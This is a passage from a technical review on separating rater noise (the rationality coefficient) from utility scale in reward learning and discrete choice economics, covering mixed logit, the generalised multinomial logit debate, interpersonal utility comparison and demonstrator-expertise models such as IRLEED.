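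| Accuracy weight is 1 | β = 2, weights 1 and 1 | β = 4, weights 1 and 0.25 | Rater 2 |
| Brevity weight is 1 | β = 2, weights 1 and 1 | β = 1, weights 4 and 1 | Rater 1 |

All three rows predict the same answers. Fixing the brevity weight assumes that both raters care equally about brevity. When two equally accurate answers differ by one unit of brevity, rater 1 picks the briefer one 88 percent of the time and rater 2 picks it 73 percent of the time, so rater 2 is noisier under this assumption. If we assume instead that they care equally about accuracy, rater 1 is noisier, because rater 1 picks the more accurate of two equally brief answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for rater 2.

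The first convention depends on the attributes' units, although it looks more neutral because it treats the attributes alike. If the modeller measures brevity in units four times as large, the fitted weights become 2 and 8 for rater 1 and 4 and 4 for rater 2. The sums are now 10 and 8, so rater 1 has the higher β.

Shen and colleagues use this convention. Their weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the temperature is 1 divided by the sum of the fitted weights, or 0.25 for rater 1 and 0.2 for rater 2. To put the attributes on comparable units, they first divide each one by its standard deviation in a separate sample of responses, so a different sample could change which rater appears noisier. They also divide the attribute differences in each pair by the largest of them, so two very similar responses count as being as far apart as two very different ones.

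If weights could be negative, a rater with fitted weights of 2 and −2 would have a sum of zero, and no β could reproduce the rater's decisive answers. Requiring nonnegative weights prevents this, but the model then cannot represent anyone who dislikes an attribute.

Shen and colleagues need the temperature because, with these standardised differences and weights that sum to 1, fixing it at 1 would keep every predicted probability between 27 and 73 percent, even for a user who always makes the same choice. But its value can't be interpreted as a measure of the user's carelessness without an argument that two users whose weights both sum to 1 care equally about the result.

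### How a prior divides the scale

A Bayesian model can return a separate β and utility size for each rater without any such convention. Let ℓ be the size of a rater's utilities, and suppose the answers fix the scale βℓ at exactly 2. On the log scale the two parts must add up to ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose the prior for each logarithm is normal with mean 0, and the variances are 0.4 for ln β and 0.1 for ln ℓ. The estimates then divide 0.693 in proportion to the variances:

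- ln β = 0.693 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.555, so β = 1.74
- ln ℓ = 0.693 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.139, so ℓ = 1.15

Swapping the variances swaps the estimates, so β becomes 1.15 and ℓ becomes 1.74. The same rater appears unusually careful under the first model and appears to have unusually strong preferences under the second.

More answers from this rater would only confirm that the product is 2. With the first pair of variances, the 95 percent interval for β runs from 1.00 to 3.03, and more answers would not narrow it. This interval is narrower than the prior's, which runs from 0.29 to 3.45, because the model has learned the product. Everything else it infers about β comes from the prior. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for combinations of attributes on which a user's comparisons never differ. Once the model has accounted for what the comparisons do determine, its posterior for these combinations is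 exactly the prior.

Fixing the size of the utilities by convention is the extreme case, in which ln ℓ has zero variance and β absorbs the whole scale. Penalties on large parameters also divide the scale between β and ℓ, though less visibly. If a fitting program minimises β² + ℓ² while keeping the product βℓ at 2, both equal about 1.41. If it minimises β² + 4ℓ² instead, β is 2 and ℓ is 1. The programmer may have chosen the penalties only to keep the fit stable.

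In a hierarchical model, other raters' answers can help to estimate the prior. They can show that log scales vary across the population with a variance of 0.5, but they cannot by themselves show whether that variance is split between utility size and noise as 0.4 and 0.1 or as 0.1 and 0.4. Choice economists have debated this problem at length.

### Whose preferences count for more

The split between utility size and noise matters when a system combines raters. Suppose three people compare A and B equally often. The log-odds of choosing A are 3 for rater 1 and −1 for raters 2 and 3, so rater 1 picks A 95 percent of the time and the others each pick it 27 percent of the time. The system's choice between A and B depends on how the modeller interprets these log-odds.

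| Treatment of the scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of preference | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | A |
| Precision about a shared utility | common gap of 0.35 | A |
| Equalised across raters | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | B |
| Ignored, with all answers pooled | A gets 49.7 percent | B, by a hair |

The second row assumes that earlier questions gave the raters coefficients of 3, 1 and 1, and fits one utility gap to all their answers. Rater 1 prevails in both of the first two rows, either because the outcome matters more to rater 1, if the scale is intensity, or because each of rater 1's answers is better evidence about something the raters share, if it is precision. Under the precision reading, a hesitant rater can gain as much influence as rater 1 by answering more often, while under the intensity reading, extra answers make a rater's utilities better known but give them no extra weight in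 the sum.

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the example of Alice and Bob. Their preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that coffee and tea differ twice as much in utility for Alice as beer and vodka do for Bob, because each person's unit of utility (c in the rater model) is arbitrary.

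Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, make the best case for treating scale as intensity. They develop the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the common unit. Psychologists usually define this just noticeable difference as the one a person detects 75 percent of the time. In the logistic model, β times that utility gap equals ln 3, or 1.10. The number of noticeable steps between two items is therefore the log-odds divided by 1.10, which gives 2.7 steps for rater 1 and 0.9 for each of the others. This number depends only on the product of β and the gap, so comparisons can identify it.

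Argenziano and Gilboa then add the axiom that if two outcomes differ only in what one person gets, society should prefer one of them exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. From this they prove that society must add up people's utilities, each divided by that person's just noticeable difference. The result fits some common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices an extra 100 metres to the car park more than a healthy one does, and a rich person notices the loss of $100 less than a poor one. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that a society could choose other weights, since noticeable differences make it meaningful to compare people's utilities but don't settle how much each person should count.

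The proposal's weakness is that noticing a difference is not the same as caring about it. A professional editor may spot small flaws of style that hardly bother her, while a hurried reader may miss an error in medical advice that could seriously harm him. Low attention also reduces the number of noticeable steps, so a rater who rushes through the questions loses influence even if the outcome matters to them. Giving weight to sensitivity also has a troubling history. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth thought that counting each person as one was a contingent result of maximising total pleasure, not part of what utility means, and his framework treated social inequality as natural.

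Intensity weighting can also reward exaggeration. If rater 2 picked B 95 percent of the time instead of 73 percent, rater 2's log-odds would go from −1 to −3, the sum would fall to −1, and B would win.

Treating scale as precision makes most sense when the question has a factual answer. If three people estimate which of two faces is older, the person who makes fewer mistakes provides better evidence and should have more influence, but caring more about the answer doesn't justify extra influence. This argument depends on the raters sharing a utility. If A is a formal reply and B a casual one, rater 1's consistent preference for A is not evidence of what raters 2 and 3 would enjoy.

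The case for equalising the scale of people's answers is that scale might reflect attention, confidence or habit, none of which entitles a person to more influence over a common decision. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this a principle of equal say. It considers several ways of putting people's utilities on one scale, such as equalising the range from best to worst or the variance. It tentatively favours equalising the variance, because two different ways of making "equal say" precise both lead to that rule under natural assumptions.

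These rules can give different results. Suppose rater 1 likes only A among four items, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and rater 2 likes B and C equally, with utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both ranges are already 1, so adding the utilities gives a three-way tie between A, B and C. But rater 1's utilities have the smaller variance, so scaling both variances to 1 gives A a total of 2.31 and B and C 2 each, and A wins. Amartya Sen made a similar point against the range rule, which its supporters had defended as fair. Setting the worst option at 0 and making the utilities sum to 1 is just as symmetrical, and can give different results.

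The result also depends on which items the calculation uses. Equalising separately on each prompt would give a rater who barely cares about a prompt as much influence over it as one who cares deeply. The article argues for equalising across all the decisions a person might face, partly because equalising decision by decision can make the system choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Equalising raters' scales can also amplify noise in reward learning. A rater who answers at random has a true scale of zero, but a finite set of answers might yield an estimated scale of 0.2 in some arbitrary direction. Rescaling that estimate to 1 multiplies the chance pattern by five and gives it the same weight as any other rater's utilities. Raters can also manipulate the results by lying. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that this is possible under any normalisation that avoids outcomes everyone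 could improve on and does not let one party dictate. A rater could, for example, pretend to be indifferent about small matters so that the normalisation magnifies their strongest preference.

### Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

The rater model allows only one kind of imperfection, which makes every choice noisier by the same factor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred from behaviour if people can be irrational in any way. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that maps rewards to behaviour and so contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Their observer knows the behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

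Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is consistent with every reward, because for any behaviour and any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does, there is some reward consistent with the person's behaviour on which the system falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

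The usual remedy in science is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find three explanations that are always close to the simplest. Applied to a rater, they are:

- The rater wants nothing and simply gives these answers.
- The rater wants only to give exactly these answers, and succeeds.
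- The rater wants to avoid giving these answers, and fails every time.

A short program can run any explanation that fits, obtain the behaviour, and wrap that behaviour in one of these three forms, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Similarly, reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation of the rater adds only a few instructions and predicts the same behaviour, much as a reversed rater and a sincere one with opposite tastes give the same comparisons.

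The other half of the argument is less secure. It requires the explanation that people would find reasonable to be much longer than these three, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative reasons and call a conjecture. A reasonable explanation must specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's views can change from one occasion to another.

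One reply is that this shows human preferences are complicated, but not that a simpler account of the behaviour exists. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and biases. The three artificial explanations would then be longer, because they would have to include that program and add something to it. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so even an explanation only ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely.

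Another reply is that the argument would also undermine physics, because any history of the universe fits a law stating that exactly those events occur. Physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any theory that predicts them correctly. A system that acts on someone's reward needs the right division between reward and planner, because two divisions that predict the same behaviour can lead the system to take opposite actions.

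People's statements about their own mistakes could help. Someone who says "I should have picked the other reply" seems to be reporting an error rather than a taste. But the observer has to assume that such statements are usually sincere and correct. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

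The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is a strong assumption of this kind. If a rater's answers are not random, it determines the direction of the rater's utilities but not their size. Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the unknown size a problem for one person, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which options the person prefers.

### When the confound is harmless

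For this reason, a system that serves one person can often ignore the split between size and noise. Shen and colleagues, for example, use only the direction of the user's weights when they blend their specialised models. A decisive user and a hesitant one whose weights have the same direction get the same blend if both directions are known exactly. The size of a reward can still matter in ordinary reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty. But the developer sets the strength of the penalty, and does not need to know how strongly the user feels to do so.

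Auctions are harder because they add up different people's costs. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers a grid operator that pays households to change when they use electricity. Households may not know what a change costs them, so the operator asks them to compare options and estimates their costs from the answers. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost and pays each household the amount that its participation saves the others. This payment rule, known as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, removes the incentive to lie about costs when households report them as exact figures.

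The main analysis by Landolt and colleagues assumes that β is known and sets it to 1. If β is unknown, comparisons give only the product of β and cost. Suppose a job would cost household 1 €2 and household 2 €1.50, and their values of β are 0.5 and 1 per euro. The products are 1 and 1.5. An operator that read these as euros would give the job to household 1, although household 2 could do it more cheaply, and would pay household 1 only €1.50, which is €0.50 less than its cost. Equal values of β would not fully solve the problem. If both were 0.5, the products would be 1 and 0.75, so the operator would correctly choose household 2 but pay it €1 for a job that costs it €1.50.

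Landolt and colleagues solve this by varying the payment. The operator offers each household the same job at two payments and records how often it picks the higher one. When the payments differ by €1, household 1 picks the higher one 62 percent of the time and household 2 does so 73 percent of the time. The log-odds of these choices, 0.5 and 1, are the households' coefficients per euro. Dividing the products by these coefficients gives the true costs of €2 and €1.50.

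Real households would probably take the extra euro almost every time, even if they were very unsure what the job would cost them. The test would then overestimate β and so underestimate their costs. Landolt and colleagues use identical jobs to keep the mathematics simple, but note that different jobs would work in principle. The operator would raise the payment for one job by €1 and measure how much the household's log-odds shift, which also gives β. The method assumes that the household is equally noisy about money and effort.

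Under that assumption, the confound no longer affects the auction's guarantees as long as β is not too close to zero. With K well-chosen questions per household, the most a household can expect to gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. An unknown β multiplies this bound by about 1/β, so a household with β = 0.1 must answer about 100 times as many questions as one with β = 1 for the same accuracy. The operator does not need to compare how strongly households feel, because the auction minimises total cost in euros and counts a euro the same for rich and poor households.

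## The dispute over scale and taste in discrete choice economics

Economists met the same confound when they studied how people choose between products, travel routes or medical tests. In a choice experiment, people pick between options that differ in price, quality and other attributes, and researchers estimate how much weight they give each attribute. One person rarely answers more than a few dozen questions, so researchers usually estimate how these weights vary across a population instead of fitting a separate model to each person. They then have to decide how much of the variation is taste and how much is noise.

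### Mixed logit

The standard tool is mixed logit, in which the attribute weights vary from person to person. Let w_ka be person k's taste weight on attribute a, and call the product

λ_ka = β_k w_ka

the person's effective weight. The log-odds of a choice are the differences between the options' attributes, each multiplied by its effective weight and then summed. Answers can therefore reveal λ_ka but not its two parts.

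The researcher assumes a shape for the distribution of effective weights, usually a normal one, and estimates its means and spreads. The probability of one person's answers is their probability under each possible set of weights, averaged over that distribution. With several answers from each person, the researcher can estimate how much the weights vary across people, just as linked answers make it possible to estimate how much raters' utility gaps vary.

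The distribution can also include correlations between tastes, for example when people who care about speed tend to care about comfort too. Ten attributes have 45 correlations, and researchers often set them all to zero to keep the model small.

### Louviere's argument

From 1999, the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and several colleagues argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in scale. Suppose one traveller has an effective weight of 1 on saving ten minutes and 2 on saving ten kroner, and another has weights of 0.5 and 1. Both would pay 5 kroner to save ten minutes, so the second may differ only in choosing less consistently. Mixed logit with uncorrelated weights instead treats the two lower weights as separate differences in taste.

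Louviere's group based the argument on models fitted separately to each person who had answered enough questions. The weights did not follow a normal distribution, and one person's weights often looked like a multiple of another's. Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and colleagues built this idea into a new model in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010). Their simplest version is a scale-only logit, in which everyone has the same tastes and only β_k varies. This is the coefficient-only model applied to attributes. With ten attributes, it needs one number to describe how people differ, whereas a mixed logit with correlated normal weights needs 55.

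The generalised multinomial logit adds personal tastes. In the notation used here, the effective weight is

λ_ka = β_k m_a + [γ + (1 − γ)β_k] η_ka

Here m_a is the average taste for attribute a, and η_ka is person k's normally distributed deviation from it. The scale β_k is lognormal with mean 1. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the scale also multiplies the personal deviations. At γ = 0 the scale multiplies everything, and the formula becomes β_k(m_a + η_ka). At γ = 1 it multiplies only the average taste. For someone with m_a = 1, η_ka = 0.5 and β_k = 2, the effective weight is 3 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If β_k is 1 for everyone, the model reduces to mixed logit with normally distributed tastes.

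In the working-paper version, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) compared these models on ten experiments about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The generalised model had the best BIC in seven experiments and the scale-only logit in the other three, so normal mixed logit never came first. In the mobile phone experiment, the scale-only logit did better than normal mixed logit while using 17 parameters instead of 45.

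One pizza experiment suggests why. Of 328 people who each made 32 choices, 24 always picked the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always picked the cheaper one. A normal distribution of tastes has thin tails, so it implies few such people. Fiebig and colleagues asked what would happen if one of two otherwise identical services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. The generalised model predicted that 8 percent of people would almost certainly choose that service and 5 percent would almost certainly avoid it. Normal mixed logit predicted almost nobody at either extreme. The generalised model also did better on people whose choices looked nearly random.

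Fiebig and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where using the BIC gave the right answer about whether scale varied in 68 of 80 cases. But all the simulated people had normally distributed tastes, with or without a varying scale. None of the simulations combined equal noise with long-tailed tastes, so the test could not show whether unusual tastes would be misclassified as differences in noise.

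### Hess and Rose's objection

Hess and Rose (2012) argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this mistake is unavoidable. They accept that people may differ in scale, but dispute that a model with a random scale can measure those differences separately from differences in taste.

Answers determine only the product of scale and taste, both for a population and for one rater. A person's scale multiplies all of that person's weights, so if scale varies across people, those with a large effective weight on time will also tend to have a large one on cost. Variation in scale therefore appears as correlation between the effective weights, and if everyone has the same tastes, the correlation is perfect.

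A mixed logit with freely correlated weights can represent this pattern, so it allows for variation in scale without a separate scale parameter. For this to hold, every weight must vary, including any built-in preference for a particular option, because a fixed weight cannot rise and fall with the others. The effective weights must also follow a distribution of the same shape in both models.

If the distributions differ in shape, one may fit better for reasons unrelated to scale. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives a distribution with a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal. Such a distribution would fit the pizza data well even if everyone were equally noisy and a few people cared enormously about price. The extreme and near-random choosers are good evidence against normally distributed weights, but they do not show that scale is the cause.

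### The Danish route choices

Hess and Rose illustrate the argument with a Danish study from 2004, in which 2,197 respondents made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Normal weights | Lognormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated weights | −9,663.57 | −9,462.84 |
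| Uncorrelated weights and a random scale | −9,367.48 | −9,326.45 |
| Correlated weights | −9,653.97 | −9,326.70 |
| Correlated weights and a random scale | −9,347.30 | −9,323.86 |

The normal distribution describes these travellers poorly. Without a random scale, the correlated model with normal weights implies that 37 percent of them prefer a longer journey and 10 percent prefer a more expensive one. Adding the random scale to this model improves the log-likelihood by 307 points with one extra parameter, so the scale seems essential when the weights are normal.

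Lognormal weights avoid this problem because they never change sign. They also make the comparison fair, because the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so multiplying the weights by a lognormal scale does not change the shape of their distribution. Adding a random scale to uncorrelated weights now improves the fit by 136 points, and the standard deviation of the log of the scale is 1.86, which is highly significant. Letting the weights correlate instead improves the fit by almost exactly the same amount. When the model includes both a random scale and correlated weights, the estimated spread of the scale falls to 0.12 and is not significantly different from zero.

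The reason is visible in the logarithms:

ln λ_ka = ln β_k + ln w_ka

If scale is independent of taste, its variance on the log scale adds the same amount to the variance of each log weight and to the covariance between them. The estimates from Hess and Rose's three best-fitting models give these totals:

| | Random scale only | Correlation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log time weight | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.63 |
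| Variance of the log cost weight | 5.61 | 5.39 | 5.63 |
| Covariance | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.45 |

The three models describe nearly the same population of effective weights. In the random-scale model, the covariance of 3.44 is the variance of the log scale, 1.86 squared, because the model assumes that tastes for time and money are uncorrelated. The correlation model assumes that everyone has the same scale, so the whole covariance must come from taste.

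Intermediate scale variances fit equally well, because the model with both features has four parameters to produce only three numbers, two variances and a covariance. Given the totals in the first column, any scale variance from 0 to about 3.6 leaves a possible distribution of tastes that makes up the rest, and all these combinations predict the same answers. Neither the estimate of 0.12 nor the estimate of 1.86 is therefore evidence about whether the Danes were equally noisy. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining small differences in log-likelihood to simulation error, since they approximated the likelihoods with random draws.

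A wrong assumption about scale can also distort conclusions about taste. Plain logit, with the same weights for everyone, implies that travellers would pay 38 kroner to save an hour. The scale-only logit fits far better but implies 9 kroner. It forces all weights to vary in proportion, so it treats differences in taste as differences in noise.

### What each model allows

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) extends the argument to other models, using the example of rebates and low-interest loans for energy-efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to one offer often respond strongly to the other, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, while variation in scale raises it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, it reflects all three causes combined, and a researcher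 cannot tell from the choices how much each contributes.

Hess and Train also explain that noise, as economists use the term, includes everything that affects a choice but is missing from the model. A traveller who always takes the scenic route will look erratic to a researcher who recorded only time and cost, and the model will give that traveller small effective weights on both.

| Model | How effective weights can vary |
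|---|---|
| Mixed logit, uncorrelated | Each weight varies separately, with no room for variation in scale |
| Mixed logit, correlated | In any pattern, including one caused by scale |
| Scale-only logit | All weights rise and fall in proportion |
| Generalised logit, uncorrelated tastes | Separately, plus one factor common to all weights |
| Generalised logit, correlated tastes | In any pattern, as in correlated mixed logit |
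| Latent class | In any pattern, through differences between groups |
| Scale-adjusted latent class | As in latent class, plus a common factor within each group |

The generalised logit usually assumes uncorrelated tastes, so the scale factor common to all the weights is its only source of correlation between them. A significant estimate of variation in scale therefore shows that the weights are correlated, but doesn't identify the cause. If the model also allows correlated tastes, it can separate scale from taste only by the shapes of the distributions assumed for them. For example, if scale is assumed to be lognormal and taste normal, the scale parameter captures whichever part of the variation looks more lognormal than normal.

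Hess and Train allow one weak test, which compares a model with free correlations to one in which scale is the only source of correlation, using the same distributional shape for both. If the simpler model fits about as well, scale could be the only cause of the correlations. But tastes could happen to produce the same pattern, or the data could be too limited to reveal the difference.

Some economists hoped to avoid the problem by working in willingness-to-pay space, where the model expresses every taste in money. If V_ki is the amount that person k would pay for option i's features, and c_i is its price, then

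log-odds_k(i over j) = π_k[(V_ki − c_i) − (V_kj − c_j)]

The values V_ki do not depend on scale, but π_k, the effective weight on price, does. A distracted traveller has a low π_k, but so does an attentive one who is too rich to care about 10 kroner, so the formula does not show which travellers are noisy. It is a convenient way to estimate what people would pay, and it gives the same predictions as the ordinary version if the assumed distributions match.

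Latent class models replace the continuous distribution with a few groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Magidson and Vermunt, in *Removing the Scale Factor Confound in Multinomial Logit Choice Models*, describe a population in which everyone has utilities of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6 for brands A, B and C, but half the people have twice the scale of the rest. The more consistent half picks A 64 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, so an ordinary latent class model may report two groups with different tastes. Their scale-adjusted version divides each taste group into subgroups whose weights are multiples of each other.

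Magidson and Vermunt tried this on 185 people's choices between coffee makers. Five taste groups with two levels of scale fitted better than five ordinary groups, and 37 percent of the respondents moved to a different group. Hess and Train reply that five tastes and two scales make ten groups, which would be expected to fit better than five. Ten groups with free weights would fit at least as well, since the model with five tastes and two scales is a special case of that model.

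### The defenders' replies

The defenders can answer that ten free groups would need far more parameters. If two groups' weights are proportional, a single multiplier describes the difference more simply than a new set of tastes. The generalised logit is also simple, adding only two parameters to normal mixed logit. Michael Keane and Nada Wasi, who helped to develop it, compared six kinds of model in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012). No model was best in every case, but the generalised logit typically beat normal mixed logit and latent class models.

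Simplicity is a good reason to use a model with few parameters, but it does not establish what the parameters mean. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show in *Discrete choice models* that groups with different tastes can easily appear to differ only in scale. In a survey about offsetting damage to marine wildlife, they separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. When the two groups were allowed different scales, a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that these people had the same tastes as the other 250. But their fitted scale was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times that of the others, which is so close to zero that any tastes would fit.

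Davis and colleagues also simulated two groups of 5,000 people, one that cared about four attributes and one that cared about only two of them. The test again found no difference in taste, and estimated the second group's scale at about a third of the first group's. This result is more dangerous than the extreme one because it looks plausible. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the weights and their significance separately for each group, which here would have shown that the second group's weights on the other two attributes were indistinguishable from zero.

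The defenders have a stronger argument from prediction. A company planning its menu needs to know how many customers will buy the cheapest pizza whatever else is on offer, and the generalised logit predicts this better than normal mixed logit. However, Keane and Wasi (2016), *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, found that a mixture of several normal distributions did better in two of three case studies. The generalised logit did well on survey choices, but the weights behind real purchases departed from the normal distribution in more complicated ways. The generalised logit also makes the same predictions if its scale is not interpreted as noise, and Keane and Wasi acknowledge that some researchers may treat it as just another distribution of weights.

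Better fit matters less for predicting totals. In the pizza data, the generalised logit and normal mixed logit both predicted that about 39 percent of people would choose a service that switched to gourmet pizza and charged $4 more. Their predictions differed on which people would do so and how certain each would be.

The defenders' best evidence that scale reflects noise is how long people took to answer, which is measured separately from their choices. In Magidson and Vermunt's analysis, 176 people each answered 18 questions about televisions, taking between 1 and 22 minutes. Completion time predicted which scale subgroup people belonged to but not which taste group. Adjusting for scale moved many respondents whom the ordinary model had classified as random into the less consistent part of a group with definite tastes. After the adjustment, one group that had seemed less sensitive to price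 than two others turned out to be more sensitive.

This is what we would expect if people who hurry make more mistakes. But people who hurry may also care less about televisions, which would shrink all their weights in the same way. Hess and Train similarly point out that when scale is linked to age or education, the estimate will include any differences in taste that go with the trait. Fiebig and colleagues had little success explaining scale by people's characteristics and the complexity of the questions. Hess and Rose still recommend using observable causes and additional measurements, because they object only to inferring variation in scale from the choices alone.

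### What carries over to reward models

Hierarchical reward models that give each rater both a rationality coefficient β_k and personal weights face the same difficulty. If the prior makes the weights independent, β_k will absorb any tendency for them to be large together. Suppose raters who value accuracy also tend to value clear sources, and everyone is equally careful. Raters who care about both will get a high β_k and look more reliable than the rest. Before concluding that raters differ in noise, a developer should check whether a model with correlated weights and the same shape of distribution predicts the answers equally well.

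The economists' point about missing attributes also applies here, since a rater who consistently chooses the funnier answer will appear careless if the model's features do not capture humour. For β_k to represent noise, it must also multiply every part of the utility difference, including a preference for the first answer on the screen. Fiebig and colleagues left similar built-in preferences unscaled because scaling them gave unstable estimates. Hess and Train reply that if these preferences are left unscaled, the common factor is no longer the scale of the utilities.

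The assumption of independent weights is harder to defend when features are learned. Time and cost are fixed attributes, so the claim that tastes for them are unrelated has a definite meaning. A neural network, however, can represent the same rewards with many different sets of features. If the weights are normally distributed, they are uncorrelated in at least one of these sets, even if they are strongly correlated in another. How much variation the model assigns to scale can therefore depend on which features the network learned.

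Hess and Rose's claim that scale appears as correlation needs qualifying for raters, because raters often disagree about whether an attribute is good or bad. Almost every traveller prefers a cheaper route, but some raters like long answers and others dislike them. Suppose tastes for length and formality are each +1 or −1, independently, and β is 0.5 for half the raters and 2 for the other half. The effective weights, β times taste, are uncorrelated because the positive and negative cases cancel. Their magnitudes are still correlated, because each rater has either two small weights or two large ones.

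A normal distribution cannot represent this pattern even with free correlations, so adding a random scale would improve the fit. But the improvement would not show that the raters differ in noise, because they could all be equally noisy, with half of them caring four times as much about style as the other half.

The dispute over the shape of the distribution matters less when each rater answers many questions. The Danish travellers answered at most eight each, so the assumed distribution strongly influenced the results. The Community Alignment users in the tests of personal weights had a median of 225 comparisons. With enough varied answers, a developer can estimate each rater's effective weights directly and see how they are distributed, although the answers still don't determine how each weight splits into β_k and w_ka.

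The objection is weakest where raters share a utility, as when they judge which of two people is older, because differences in taste then cannot explain why their answers differ. The scale-only logit assumes a shared utility, so it is easier to defend for such judgements than for choices between pizzas.

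## Models that estimate both kinds of parameter

Choice economists mostly use scale and taste parameters to predict what a population will choose. In reward learning, the usual aim is to recover a shared utility, and per-rater parameters help stop careless and dissenting raters from distorting it. Two recent models give each rater both kinds of parameter for this purpose. IRLEED estimates a noise level and a personal reward for each rater, although the data cannot determine the split between them. Heterogeneous judge-aware ranking replaces the noise level with a quantity that is identifiable from comparisons.

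### Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses demonstrations, which record what people do instead of which item they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward a demonstrator was pursuing. The standard version describes each action by features f, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, θ·f. It adjusts the weights θ until the behaviour it predicts has the same average features as the demonstrations. If the demonstrators differ in skill, the learned behaviour therefore earns no more true reward than the average demonstrator did.

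IRLEED, named after the initials of the paper's title, adds two parameters for each demonstrator i. The deviation ε_i is the difference between the weights that i follows and the true weights θ, and the precision β_i is a rationality coefficient. The probability of taking action a in situation s is

π_i(a | s) ∝ e^(β_i Q_i(s, a))

Here Q_i is the immediate reward, (θ + ε_i)·f, plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow.

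When every action has a certain outcome and we ignore discounting, this becomes a familiar model. If f(τ) is the total of the features along a sequence of actions τ, the log-odds of one sequence over another are

β_i(θ + ε_i)·[f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)]

This is the full model for comparisons, with θ·f as the consensus utility and ε_i·f as the utility deviation.

To fit the parameters, IRLEED compares each demonstrator's average features with the ones it predicts. Call the difference g_i. The slopes of the log-likelihood are

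- for the shared weights θ: Σ β_i g_i
- for the deviation ε_i: β_i g_i
- for the precision β_i: (θ + ε_i)·g_i

Suppose a demonstrator's games contain 6 coins and 2 collisions on average, while the model predicts 5 and 3. Then g_i is (1, −1). With β_i = 2, this demonstrator contributes (2, −2) to the gradients for both θ and ε_i, which raises the weight on coins and lowers the weight on collisions. If the current weights θ + ε_i are 1 per coin and −0.5 per collision, the slope for β_i is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so β_i rises. The demonstrator earned more reward under these weights than the model predicted, so they probably choose less randomly than β_i = 2 implies.

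Each demonstrator contributes the same update term to θ and ε_i, but θ's update sums the terms from all demonstrators. If five demonstrators with equal precision all show the same gap, one update with the same step size for both parameters moves θ five times as far as each ε_i. If their gaps cancel, only the ε_i move. The updates therefore tend to put shared preferences into θ and personal ones into ε_i, but this split results from the algorithm's path, not from the likelihood.

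### Every shared reward fits equally well

The likelihood depends on demonstrator i only through the product

u_i = β_i(θ + ε_i)

Beliaev and Pedarsani use this product to derive the three slopes. The product does not change if we add any vector to θ and subtract the same vector from every ε_i. Each demonstrator also has a separate free scale, whereas the raters in the coefficient-only model of Shejole and colleagues share one.

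Suppose two drivers' behaviour fits weights on speed and comfort of u₁ = (2, 2) and u₂ = (4, 0). All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Shared weights θ | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | β = 2, ε = (0, 0) | β = 4, ε = (0, −1) |
| (1, 0) | β = 2, ε = (0, 1) | β = 4, ε = (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | β = 2, ε = (1, 1) | β = 4, ε = (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | β = 2, ε = (2, 2) | β = 4, ε = (2, 1) |

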